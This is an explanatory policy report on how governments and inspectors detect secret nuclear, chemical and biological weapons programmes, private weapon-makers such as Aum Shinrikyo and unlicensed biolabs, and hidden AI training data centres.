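Purchases can also reveal a programme. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which announced two months later that it would give up its weapons programme. Libya had already been negotiating, so the seizure wasn't the only reason for its decision.

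Intelligence agencies now search trade, finance and shipping records for patterns that suggest nuclear procurement. This bulk monitoring may become less effective if 3D printing lets states make parts they now have to import.

The National Academies considered human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons or nuclear material. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, publicly revealed details of Israel's undeclared programme in 1986. Even Iraq and North Korea, both highly secretive, have had senior defectors. The Soviet Union learned many technical details of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, from people who worked on it.

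Inspectors can make such disclosures more likely by interviewing staff in confidence. The National Academies also discuss societal verification, in which countries would make it illegal to work on a banned programme, require citizens to report any such work, and protect those who report it. That protection would be hard to guarantee in the countries where informants need it most, and a democracy may punish informants too, as Israel did when it imprisoned Vanunu for 18 years.

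### Sampling the air from a distance

Swipe samples require access to the building. Detecting a secret plant from many kilometres away would be far more useful, and some nuclear work releases substances that travel that far. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap and that sensitive instruments can detect downwind. But commercial plants have released so much of it that a small new source can be hard to pick out. Centrifuge plants leak very little, and most of what escapes soon turns into particles that settle nearby.

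Kemp (2016) reviewed the field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* and reported that no country or agency had deployed a robust system for detecting weapons programmes from environmental signals. Kemp attributes this to high costs, limits in detector technology, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals themselves. That uncertainty matters because, if nobody knows how much a hidden plant would emit, finding nothing in an air sample is only weak evidence that there is no plant.

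Kemp expects research to improve these methods, but thinks countermeasures will force long-term verification to rely on something else. Wide-area sampling also faces a legal obstacle, since the Additional Protocol allows it only if the IAEA's governing board approves. These limits are unfortunate for civil liberties because air sampling, like sewage testing at a treatment plant, reveals almost nothing about any individual.

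Nuclear explosions are much easier to detect from afar. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors for seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network is meant to detect at least 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions, which are less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But by the time a state conducts a test, it already has a working nuclear device.

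### Why the material is easier to find than the weapon

A nuclear weapons programme is easiest to find while it is producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes specialised equipment and usually a large plant, and some methods release detectable gases. But Allison and Herzog point out that a weapon can be assembled in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Assembly involves few people and little power, and much of the work could pass for conventional explosives research.

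Inspectors concentrate on fissile material, since no state can build a nuclear bomb without it. Centrifuges have made uranium enrichment harder to detect, because a centrifuge plant is much smaller than older enrichment plants and uses a fraction of the electricity. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow.

Once a state has made the material for nuclear weapons, hiding it is fairly easy. The National Academies estimated that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons or the material for them. Instruments can detect the radiation from no more than about 100 metres away, even if nothing shields it. A government could use an ordinary warehouse with few staff and move the containers in commercial vans without an escort. Satellites would probably miss all of this. If inspectors lose track of material they used to monitor, they may have to search a large country for something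 very small.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare any weapons and weapons factories, as well as civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, finishing in the United States in 2023. They also visit some civilian plants each year. During these visits, a company can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or limiting what inspectors see, if it addresses their concerns another way.

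Routine inspections can check declared sites, but a state that is making nerve agent is unlikely to declare the factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, at short notice. The accused state can't refuse, although a private owner may be able to insist on a warrant. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

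No member has ever requested such an inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused state could request an inspection in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent, whether the suspicion was wrong or the evidence was already gone. Each year without a request also makes the first one a more hostile act. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but this can't be measured.

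Syria was an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let other countries remove them. In 2017 it used the nerve agent sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Syria had therefore either kept some of its stock or made more. The convention's members responded with special investigations and sanctions, but did not ask for a challenge inspection.

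### Biological weapons and the talks of 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Countries spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add verification, but the talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for years, points out in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. That may be right, but without inspections it's difficult to know how many states have complied.

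A new working group began negotiating in 2023. It planned 60 days of meetings, 10 of them on compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026).

By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had formally or provisionally accepted 93.5 per cent of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had also settled almost all of the passages on verification, but those passages only list what future discussions about verification might cover. Even if every country accepted them, the convention would still provide no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory.

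The final report also needs consensus, and the paragraphs a country has accepted do not bind it until all countries agree on the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the term "legally-binding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over how far countries may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment.

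The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Biological inspections would still be years away even if the group reached one.

### Two programmes that outsiders missed, and one that did not exist

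Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the declared material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists at the same centre were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings that the inspectors had no practical right to enter. One of the enrichment methods used huge electromagnets and was so old-fashioned that Western analysts weren't looking for it.

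The accounting was correct but covered only what Iraq had declared. Procurement monitoring also failed, because export authorities did not connect the many purchases of equipment Iraq made abroad. Satellites had photographed some of the buildings, but analysts did not recognise their purpose. After Iraq lost the 1991 war, a defector described the magnets, and inspectors with much wider powers found the programme.

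The Soviet biological programme was larger and lasted longer. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed diseases such as plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but outsiders couldn't examine the site or the patients, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

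In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed. Outside scientists could then investigate the outbreak. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military plant.

Physical evidence existed from 1979, but the state being investigated controlled access to it. Satellite images couldn't show whether a plant was making weapons or vaccines. A human source exposed the programme only after about 15 years, which suggests that a secret kept by so many people won't necessarily leak early.

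The British and American governments invaded Iraq in 2003 after wrongly claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The Butler Review (2004), a British inquiry led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, re-examined the sources behind Britain's claims about Iraqi weapons. The foreign intelligence service, MI6, had five main human sources. It withdrew one source's reports as unreliable. Another had passed on important claims from a contact whose reporting was open to doubt, and a third had partly repeated what people in his circle said. The two whom MI6 still trusted had sent less alarming reports than the others. The claim that Iraq had recently made biological agents was based on a foreign agency's reports, which were also seriously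 flawed.

Human intelligence is the surest way to find a hidden weapons stockpile, but it was also the main source of evidence for Iraqi stockpiles that did not exist. If a defector leads inspectors to a building, they can confirm or disprove the claim within days. Many of the claims about Iraq were second-hand and included no location to check.

Analysts also misread gaps in Iraq's weapons accounts. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and kept poor records of the destruction, so it couldn't prove they were gone. Governments took the missing quantities as a sign of hidden weapons. In South Africa, inspectors had resolved a similar discrepancy by measuring the waste, but much of the Iraqi evidence no longer existed.

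Butler thought that past failure had made this worse. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake, so they tended towards worst-case estimates, which lost their caveats as they circulated.

The inspectors did much better. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Butler was surprised that officials did not re-evaluate their intelligence as these results came in. The inspectors had not yet proved that Iraq was disarmed, but they were checking sites directly while the governments relied on a handful of informants.

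### A model of hiding and detection

Technology may change how often states get away with secret programmes. Allison and Herzog worry that AI could replace some of the experts a nuclear programme needs, and that 3D printing could replace some of its imports. Detection technology is improving too, but governments have historically upgraded it in bursts after crises such as those over Iraq and the Khan network, while commercial technology improves continuously.

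Allison and Herzog represent this race with a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection in year t, and D(t) is the world's ability to detect the proliferator. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which favours detection. These starting values are assumptions, as there is no unit for the ability to hide a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure analysis, not as a prediction.

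The model then converts the index into a probability of detection. With ordinary detection technology, the formula is:

Probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

At the starting value of −30, this gives a probability above 99.99 per cent. The probability falls to about 89 per cent at −5, 55 per cent at 0 and 12 per cent at +10. Almost all of the change happens within a narrow range, so the results depend heavily on when P overtakes D. In the mildest scenario, P overtakes D after a little more than six years.

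Finally, the model assumes one attempt at a secret weapons programme every 20 years on average. This comes from giving each of about ten technically capable states a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year. Some versions let the rate rise to as much as four times that level if hiding becomes much easier. Others add a "moonshot", a set of three large and early improvements in detection. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

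| Growth in the ability to hide | No changes | With moonshot | More attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI (doubles every 3 years) | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Disruptive AI (about every 2 years) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI (every 7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the fastest scenario, better detection barely helps unless the number of attempts would otherwise rise. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then have to restrict the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when hiding improves quickly, introducing a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than doubling its size. This seems the most useful result, since it doesn't depend on any particular percentage being correct.

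There are good reasons to doubt the percentages. A state's ability to hide a programme may improve much more slowly than AI does, because the state still needs uranium, buildings and machinery. The model allows for this only by capping P at 120, which is another assumed number. Allison and Herzog report that their results are stable when they change the rate of attempts or the initial gap by up to 20 per cent, but the true values could easily differ from the assumed ones by more than that.

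The historical check is also weak because it can count only programmes that somebody found. Allison and Herzog count four major secret nuclear efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two began before 1991, and the other two give a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to the assumed 0.05. If detection often fails, the true number of attempts is higher, but nobody can tell from this list by how much.

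### What inspectors can see in Iran

The IAEA's biggest current problem in Iran is lack of access, which better sensors would not fix. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its enriched uranium, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

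The missing stock includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent typical of weapons. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said that it could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this doesn't mean Iran has one. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have been unable to for well over a year.

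Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets. In November 2026 the agency said it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

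In June 2026, after the two sides in a new war signed a preliminary agreement, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By November the talks had stalled and the bombed sites were still closed. Grossi maintains that Iran is legally obliged to allow access. Iran says it is committed to resuming safeguards when conditions permit, but that it can't discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. On 29 November its nuclear chief ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

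Iran also argues that inspections of the bombed sites would supply intelligence for another attack, and points to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The argument suits a government with something to hide, but it isn't absurd. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. States are less likely to admit inspectors if they expect an enemy to use the findings to plan an attack.

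The longer the gap lasts, the harder it will be to work out what happened to the uranium. Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some. If inspectors return and can't account for all of it, governments will have to judge whether the rest is buried or hidden, much as they had to judge what had become of Iraq's missing weapons in 2003.

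## How are private makers of biological, chemical and explosive weapons found?

Unlike Iran, which can keep inspectors away from a bombed nuclear site, a private group can't keep out police who have a warrant. But the police still depend on someone noticing the work and on their own leaders acting in time. Japanese police had a strong warning four months before the worst chemical attack in the country's peacetime history.

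### What Aum Shinrikyo built

Shoko Asahara founded the religious group Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. He predicted a catastrophic war, and the group set out to make its own weapons. It recruited science graduates, bought chemicals through companies it controlled, and built laboratories and workshops in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the group's weapons programme with the help of insiders. Members tried to produce and spread anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, but these efforts failed and caused no known deaths. Aum's main plant for making the nerve agent sarin never worked as planned, but its chemists made enough in smaller batches to attack two cities.

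Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought the difference came from the skills involved, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a known procedure. One group's failure is weak evidence that private makers can't produce biological weapons, but NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that there are few other cases to learn from.

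### What the Japanese police knew

Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time, said almost nothing about the case for decades. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) is based on interviews with him, and most of the later dates below come from his account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer acting for families of Aum members disappears with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge is in their home, but police make no arrests. |
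| June 1994 | Sarin kills eight people and injures more than 600 in the city of Matsumoto. |
| 16 November 1994 | The police research institute reports a breakdown product of sarin in soil near an Aum site in Kamikuishiki. |
| 25 November 1994 | The criminal bureau sets out a plan to search Aum sites, starting within two to three months. |
| 15 December 1994 | Police leaders meet for an hour and decide that a search would be premature. |
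| 28 February 1995 | Aum members abduct a notary office employee in Tokyo. The Tokyo police then join the investigation. |
| 17 March 1995 | The agency and the Tokyo police effectively settle on a search on 22 March. |
| 20 March 1995 | Aum members release sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people die and more than 6,000 suffer injuries. |

Police searched Aum's sites two days after the subway attack. The delay had also given the group time to destroy most of its sarin after a newspaper reported the soil result on 1 January 1995, though Aum kept some of the chemicals for making more.

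### Did religious freedom protect Aum?

A common explanation for the delay is that Japan's protection of religion constrained the police, and this is partly right. The Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation in 1989, which limited how closely officials could supervise it, and the postwar constitution was a reaction to the state's earlier persecution of religious groups. Scholars of the case often list reluctance to investigate religious bodies among the causes, along with divided jurisdictions and a lack of initiative.

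Kakimi instead says that the police lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in two unlawful confinement cases, which were to be the legal basis for the searches. They relied on these cases because Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995. A gap in the criminal law therefore seems to have mattered more here than any special protection for religion.

Divided jurisdictions made the problem worse. Japan's police are organised by prefecture, and Aum's suspected crimes were spread over several prefectures. The Tokyo force had the people and equipment for a large operation but joined only after a kidnapping in its area. Even then, it wanted to search the Tokyo sites early, while the national police agency wanted to search everywhere at once. Senior officers met again on 19 March and still couldn't agree on the arrangements.

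Kobayashi (2025), in *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack*, mainly blames police leaders for never clearly telling their intelligence department what information they needed, and considers this a bigger problem than any lack of ability to collect or analyse information. Similarly, the scholar Mark Mullins thought in 1997 that the concerns known about Aum before the subway attack had warranted a more serious police inquiry, according to a quotation on Apologetics Index, a website critical of cults.

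Kakimi was describing his own decisions 30 years later, so his account needs some caution. Nervousness about religion could also have made police leaders want more evidence without anyone saying so. That may well explain some of the leniency between 1989 and 1994. It doesn't explain the last four months well, because the police then had physical evidence of sarin and a plan to search, and their leaders chose to wait. Kakimi now says they could have searched earlier on the suspicion of sarin.

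More surveillance of the public would probably not have helped at that stage, and it might have added to the confusion. After the Matsumoto attack, police spent months suspecting a local resident who had reported it and whose wife was among the injured.

### Sellers who report suspicious purchases

A seller might have become suspicious of Aum's chemical purchases years before the police tested any soil. The European Union now relies heavily on sellers to find bomb-makers. Since February 2021, Regulation 2019/1148 has covered the precursors of home-made explosives, many of which have ordinary uses in gardening or cleaning.

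Private customers can't buy the riskiest of these chemicals above set strengths, although a member state may license some purchases. Business customers have to identify themselves and say what the chemical is for, and the seller keeps this information for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases, including attempted ones, to a national contact point within 24 hours. They must also report thefts and large losses.

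Britain's Poisons Act imposes similar duties and requires private buyers of the most dangerous chemicals to have a Home Office licence. In the United States, buyers need a federal licence or permit for explosives, but reporting most shop sales of precursors is voluntary. A federal programme that required security measures at high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023.

The European system is less intrusive than a pharmacy log, because police usually get a private customer's name only if that person applies for a licence or arouses suspicion. But shop assistants have to decide what is suspicious, and some will suspect a customer with a foreign accent more readily than one who places an unusual order.

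A seller's report can stop an attack. In February 2011, a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from a student in Texas, and a freight company alerted the local police. Investigators found that the student was preparing to build bombs, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison.

A report helps only if someone follows it up. In late 2010, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from abroad. The list included Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in July 2011. The official inquiry found that the service could have become aware of him with better working methods, but did not conclude that it could have prevented the attacks. His purchase was small and legal, so an officer reading the list would have had little reason to pick him out.

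### Registers of dangerous pathogens

Governments register the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The United States calls these pathogens and certain toxins select agents. A laboratory must register before it acquires one, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture review the registrations and inspect the laboratories.

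British laboratories must notify the Home Office before they hold a listed pathogen, and the police can ask who has access to it. EU law requires employers to notify a national authority before staff first work with the more hazardous agents, but this is mainly a workplace safety rule. Security licensing varies by country.

These registers affect relatively few people, nearly all of them professionals who know they are on a list. The registers work well for tracking legitimate laboratories, but a person who secretly obtains a pathogen will not appear in them.

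### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA with a chosen sequence from a commercial supplier, or make it themselves with a benchtop machine. Either method could give someone part or all of a pathogen's genetic material without a sample of the pathogen. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the software flags an order, staff decide whether to ask the customer about it, refuse it or contact the authorities.

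On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding, partly because of fears that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages and should be fully in force by October 2027.

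The policy improves on voluntary screening but has gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objects that it covers only researchers with federal money and that some of its key wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for making the policy work but, according to 王, has not received enough extra money to do so.

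Only Congress can extend the DNA screening policy beyond federal grantees, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would do so by directing the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The cost to industry may be modest, since many leading American companies already meet the proposed standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026).

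Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

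| System | What it collects | Who reviews it | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives-precursor reports | Suspicious sales, thefts, details of business buyers | Sellers, then police or a national contact point | Mostly voluntary for shop sales | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Pathogen registration | Which laboratories hold listed pathogens, and who has access | Health, agriculture or interior ministries, with police checks in some countries | Mandatory | Mandatory | Safety notification mandatory, security rules vary |
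| DNA-order screening | Sequence ordered, customer's identity and purpose | Supplier's staff, then the authorities if necessary | Mandatory for federally funded researchers, in stages | Voluntary | Proposed |

DNA screening reduces customers' privacy very little as long as each supplier examines only its own orders, because a company has to know a sequence to make it. Customers would lose more privacy if suppliers pooled their records. Pooling would make it easier to notice a worrying pattern across several companies, but it would also create a database of unpublished research, which could be valuable to competitors and spies.

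*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for enough secrecy that a malicious customer can't easily tell which suppliers are lax. That secrecy is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the screening works and whether suppliers treat customers fairly.

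### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a building code officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in white coats, laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. Some vials had labels such as HIV. Nobody had a licence to run a laboratory there.

Harper referred the matter to Fresno County and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed the site had no weapons of mass destruction, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. City officials got an inspection warrant and returned in March 2023. They then spent weeks asking the CDC for help, but the agency came to Reedley only after the local congressman intervened.

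Using only the labels on the vials, the CDC listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including those that cause tuberculosis and malaria. It tested none of the vials, even though many had coded labels or no label and the local authorities offered to pay for testing. One CDC official wrote that the material the agency could identify was not regulated as a select agent and was not a serious threat to public health. Another told the city that the CDC could not legally test a vial unless the label named a select agent. The committee thinks this was wrong, and points out that the CDC tested unlabelled powder during the anthrax attacks of 2001.

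During the clean-up, local officials reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". They destroyed its contents under a court order before the CDC replied to their email, so nobody can now find out what was in it. No photograph of the label was available. The committee judged that, apart from Ebola, the labelled pathogens did not fit a biological weapons programme.

Each agency looked for something within its own remit, and none was responsible for unlicensed private laboratories. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had bought pathogens from accredited American laboratories. Federal law required sellers to check buyers of select agents, but not buyers of other pathogens, so sales of tuberculosis bacteria were less strictly regulated than sales of cold medicine. The committee suggests asking buyers for photo identification, but that alone might not have stopped Zhu, who was using a false name. A check on his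 company, which was little more than a website and some corporate paperwork, would probably have been more effective.

The committee also found evidence that the laboratory had imported infectious material without a permit. Border checks may miss such imports because officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedures for identifying it (Atanda, 2026, *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*).

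A jury convicted Zhu in May 2026 of offences including conspiracy, selling more than a million false Covid-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Zhu has asked for a new trial, and the court has set sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

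Local government bore much of the cost. The clean-up cost $350,000, and the city and county had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). The city of Fresno and the county have since passed rules for private laboratories. A federal bill on the subject, H.R. 5747, was still with a subcommittee in February 2026.

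### A garage in Las Vegas and a home in Irvine

Material linked to Zhu turned up again in January 2026, in the garage of a Las Vegas house rented out for short stays. A house cleaner contacted the FBI. According to Spears, in *Police source describes falling deathly ill after entering garage*, the cleaner said that she and a colleague had become seriously ill about five days after going into the garage in April 2025. Nobody has established that the material made them ill.

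The response was much stronger than in Reedley. Police and federal agents searched two houses, and the FBI sent 1,266 samples to a laboratory. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that most of what they recovered was consistent with parts for diagnostic tests, and that the old influenza samples showed no sign of engineering. The FBI saw no continuing threat to public health. That may well be right, but *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from the regional counter-terrorism centre SNCTC, lists only 15 items as tested, with more tests to come.

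The slides also list a lack of "clear authority to regulate or investigate" as a lesson of the case, three years after Reedley. Boxes had apparently been in the garage since late 2023. Prosecutors later dropped the federal charges against the property manager, who still faced a county hazardous waste charge, according to KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*.

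Tips from the public also lead police to people who may have done nothing wrong. In February 2026, a landlord in Irvine, California, found a home laboratory belonging to a 17-year-old student, whose lawyer said he was looking for a cancer treatment. Federal agents took his equipment, but prosecutors brought no charges. Months later, a neighbour at the family's other home reported a chemical smell and barrels, and the FBI came back, according to FOX 11's *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*. The landlord had reason to worry because there were signs of a fire. But the student had no licence or register entry that the second team of officers could have checked to learn what they were dealing with.

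### Outreach to amateur biologists

Amateur biologists work at home or in shared community laboratories. In 2004 the FBI investigated an artist who kept harmless bacteria for an exhibition, and the case made many amateurs wary of the authorities. From about 2009 the bureau tried a friendlier approach. Agents attended meetings, explained what might worry the FBI, and gave amateurs a local contact. In 2012 the FBI paid for amateurs from several countries to attend a conference in California.

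Some of the amateurs, particularly in Europe, objected that this was surveillance under another name. An agent who attends meetings learns who belongs to the group and what they are working on, and can record it. Members may feel unable to ask a federal agent to leave. The bureau also encourages members to report one another, which could make them reluctant to discuss unusual but lawful projects.

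A friendly conversation can still end up in a file, so the objection is fair. But outreach is much less intrusive than using a covert informant, because people know they are talking to the FBI and can choose what to say. Since 2008, FBI rules have allowed agents to use informants in preliminary inquiries without specific evidence of wrongdoing. If a club discovers that one of its members was reporting on it, the other members will probably be less willing to call the FBI when something worries them.

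Outreach would not have worked against Aum, which did not want to meet the police. An informant inside the group might have helped, and former members and their families were already trying to tell the authorities about it. Covert informants are easiest to defend when there is already evidence against a particular group, as there was with Aum. There was no comparable evidence against amateur biologists in general, so outreach is the better choice for them, provided the FBI publishes rules on what its agents may record and how long they may keep it.

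## How could a government find a hidden AI data centre?

The sites that train leading AI models are among the largest electricity users in their regions, unlike a home laboratory, which can fit in a garage. No international agreement limits AI training yet, so no inspectorate has had to search for a secret site. Evidence on how to find one comes mostly from research on data centres that companies build openly and from efforts to stop chip smuggling.

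### How big a large AI site is

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. The rest of the server hardware brings the total to about 128 megawatts, because Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. That is close to the usual estimate of 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total nearer 150 because they also count the switches that connect the servers. Even 130 megawatts is roughly what 120,000 American homes use.

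The chips alone would have cost about $3 billion when new, at about $30,000 each. The site also needs technicians for as long as it runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour. Software can handle some failures, but technicians have to clean cables and replace parts by hand.

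Nobody publishes a complete list of data centres this large. Hundreds to low thousands of sites exceed 10 megawatts, and the number this large is certainly smaller, though it is growing fast. Some are much larger, such as the one Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, which draws about 691 megawatts, according to an estimate reported by TechSpot. Aluminium smelters and some other factories use as much power, but there are few of them and they look different from data centres. A search at this scale would therefore involve companies and hardly any private individuals.

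However, the site needed to reach a given level of AI capability is getting smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these would cut the power needed by a factor of almost five each year. A capability that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 27 in a year and 6 in two years, if the operator could get the newest chips.

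Those rates date from 2024 and may not hold. Anyone who wants to match the most advanced models will still need a very large cluster, because the leading companies keep enlarging theirs. Looking for big sites therefore works better against a secret project that aims to overtake everyone else than against one that aims to reach a level others passed two years ago.

### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies the same methods to data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres usually show the large pale roof of the main hall, rows of backup generators, the fans of cooling towers and the substation that takes power from the grid. A warehouse can have a similar roof,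 but it has loading bays along its sides instead of cooling equipment.

Analysts can check an operator's public statements against satellite images taken months apart. The Emirati company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that part of the foundations was still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an outside analyst could see that the building was months behind its original schedule.

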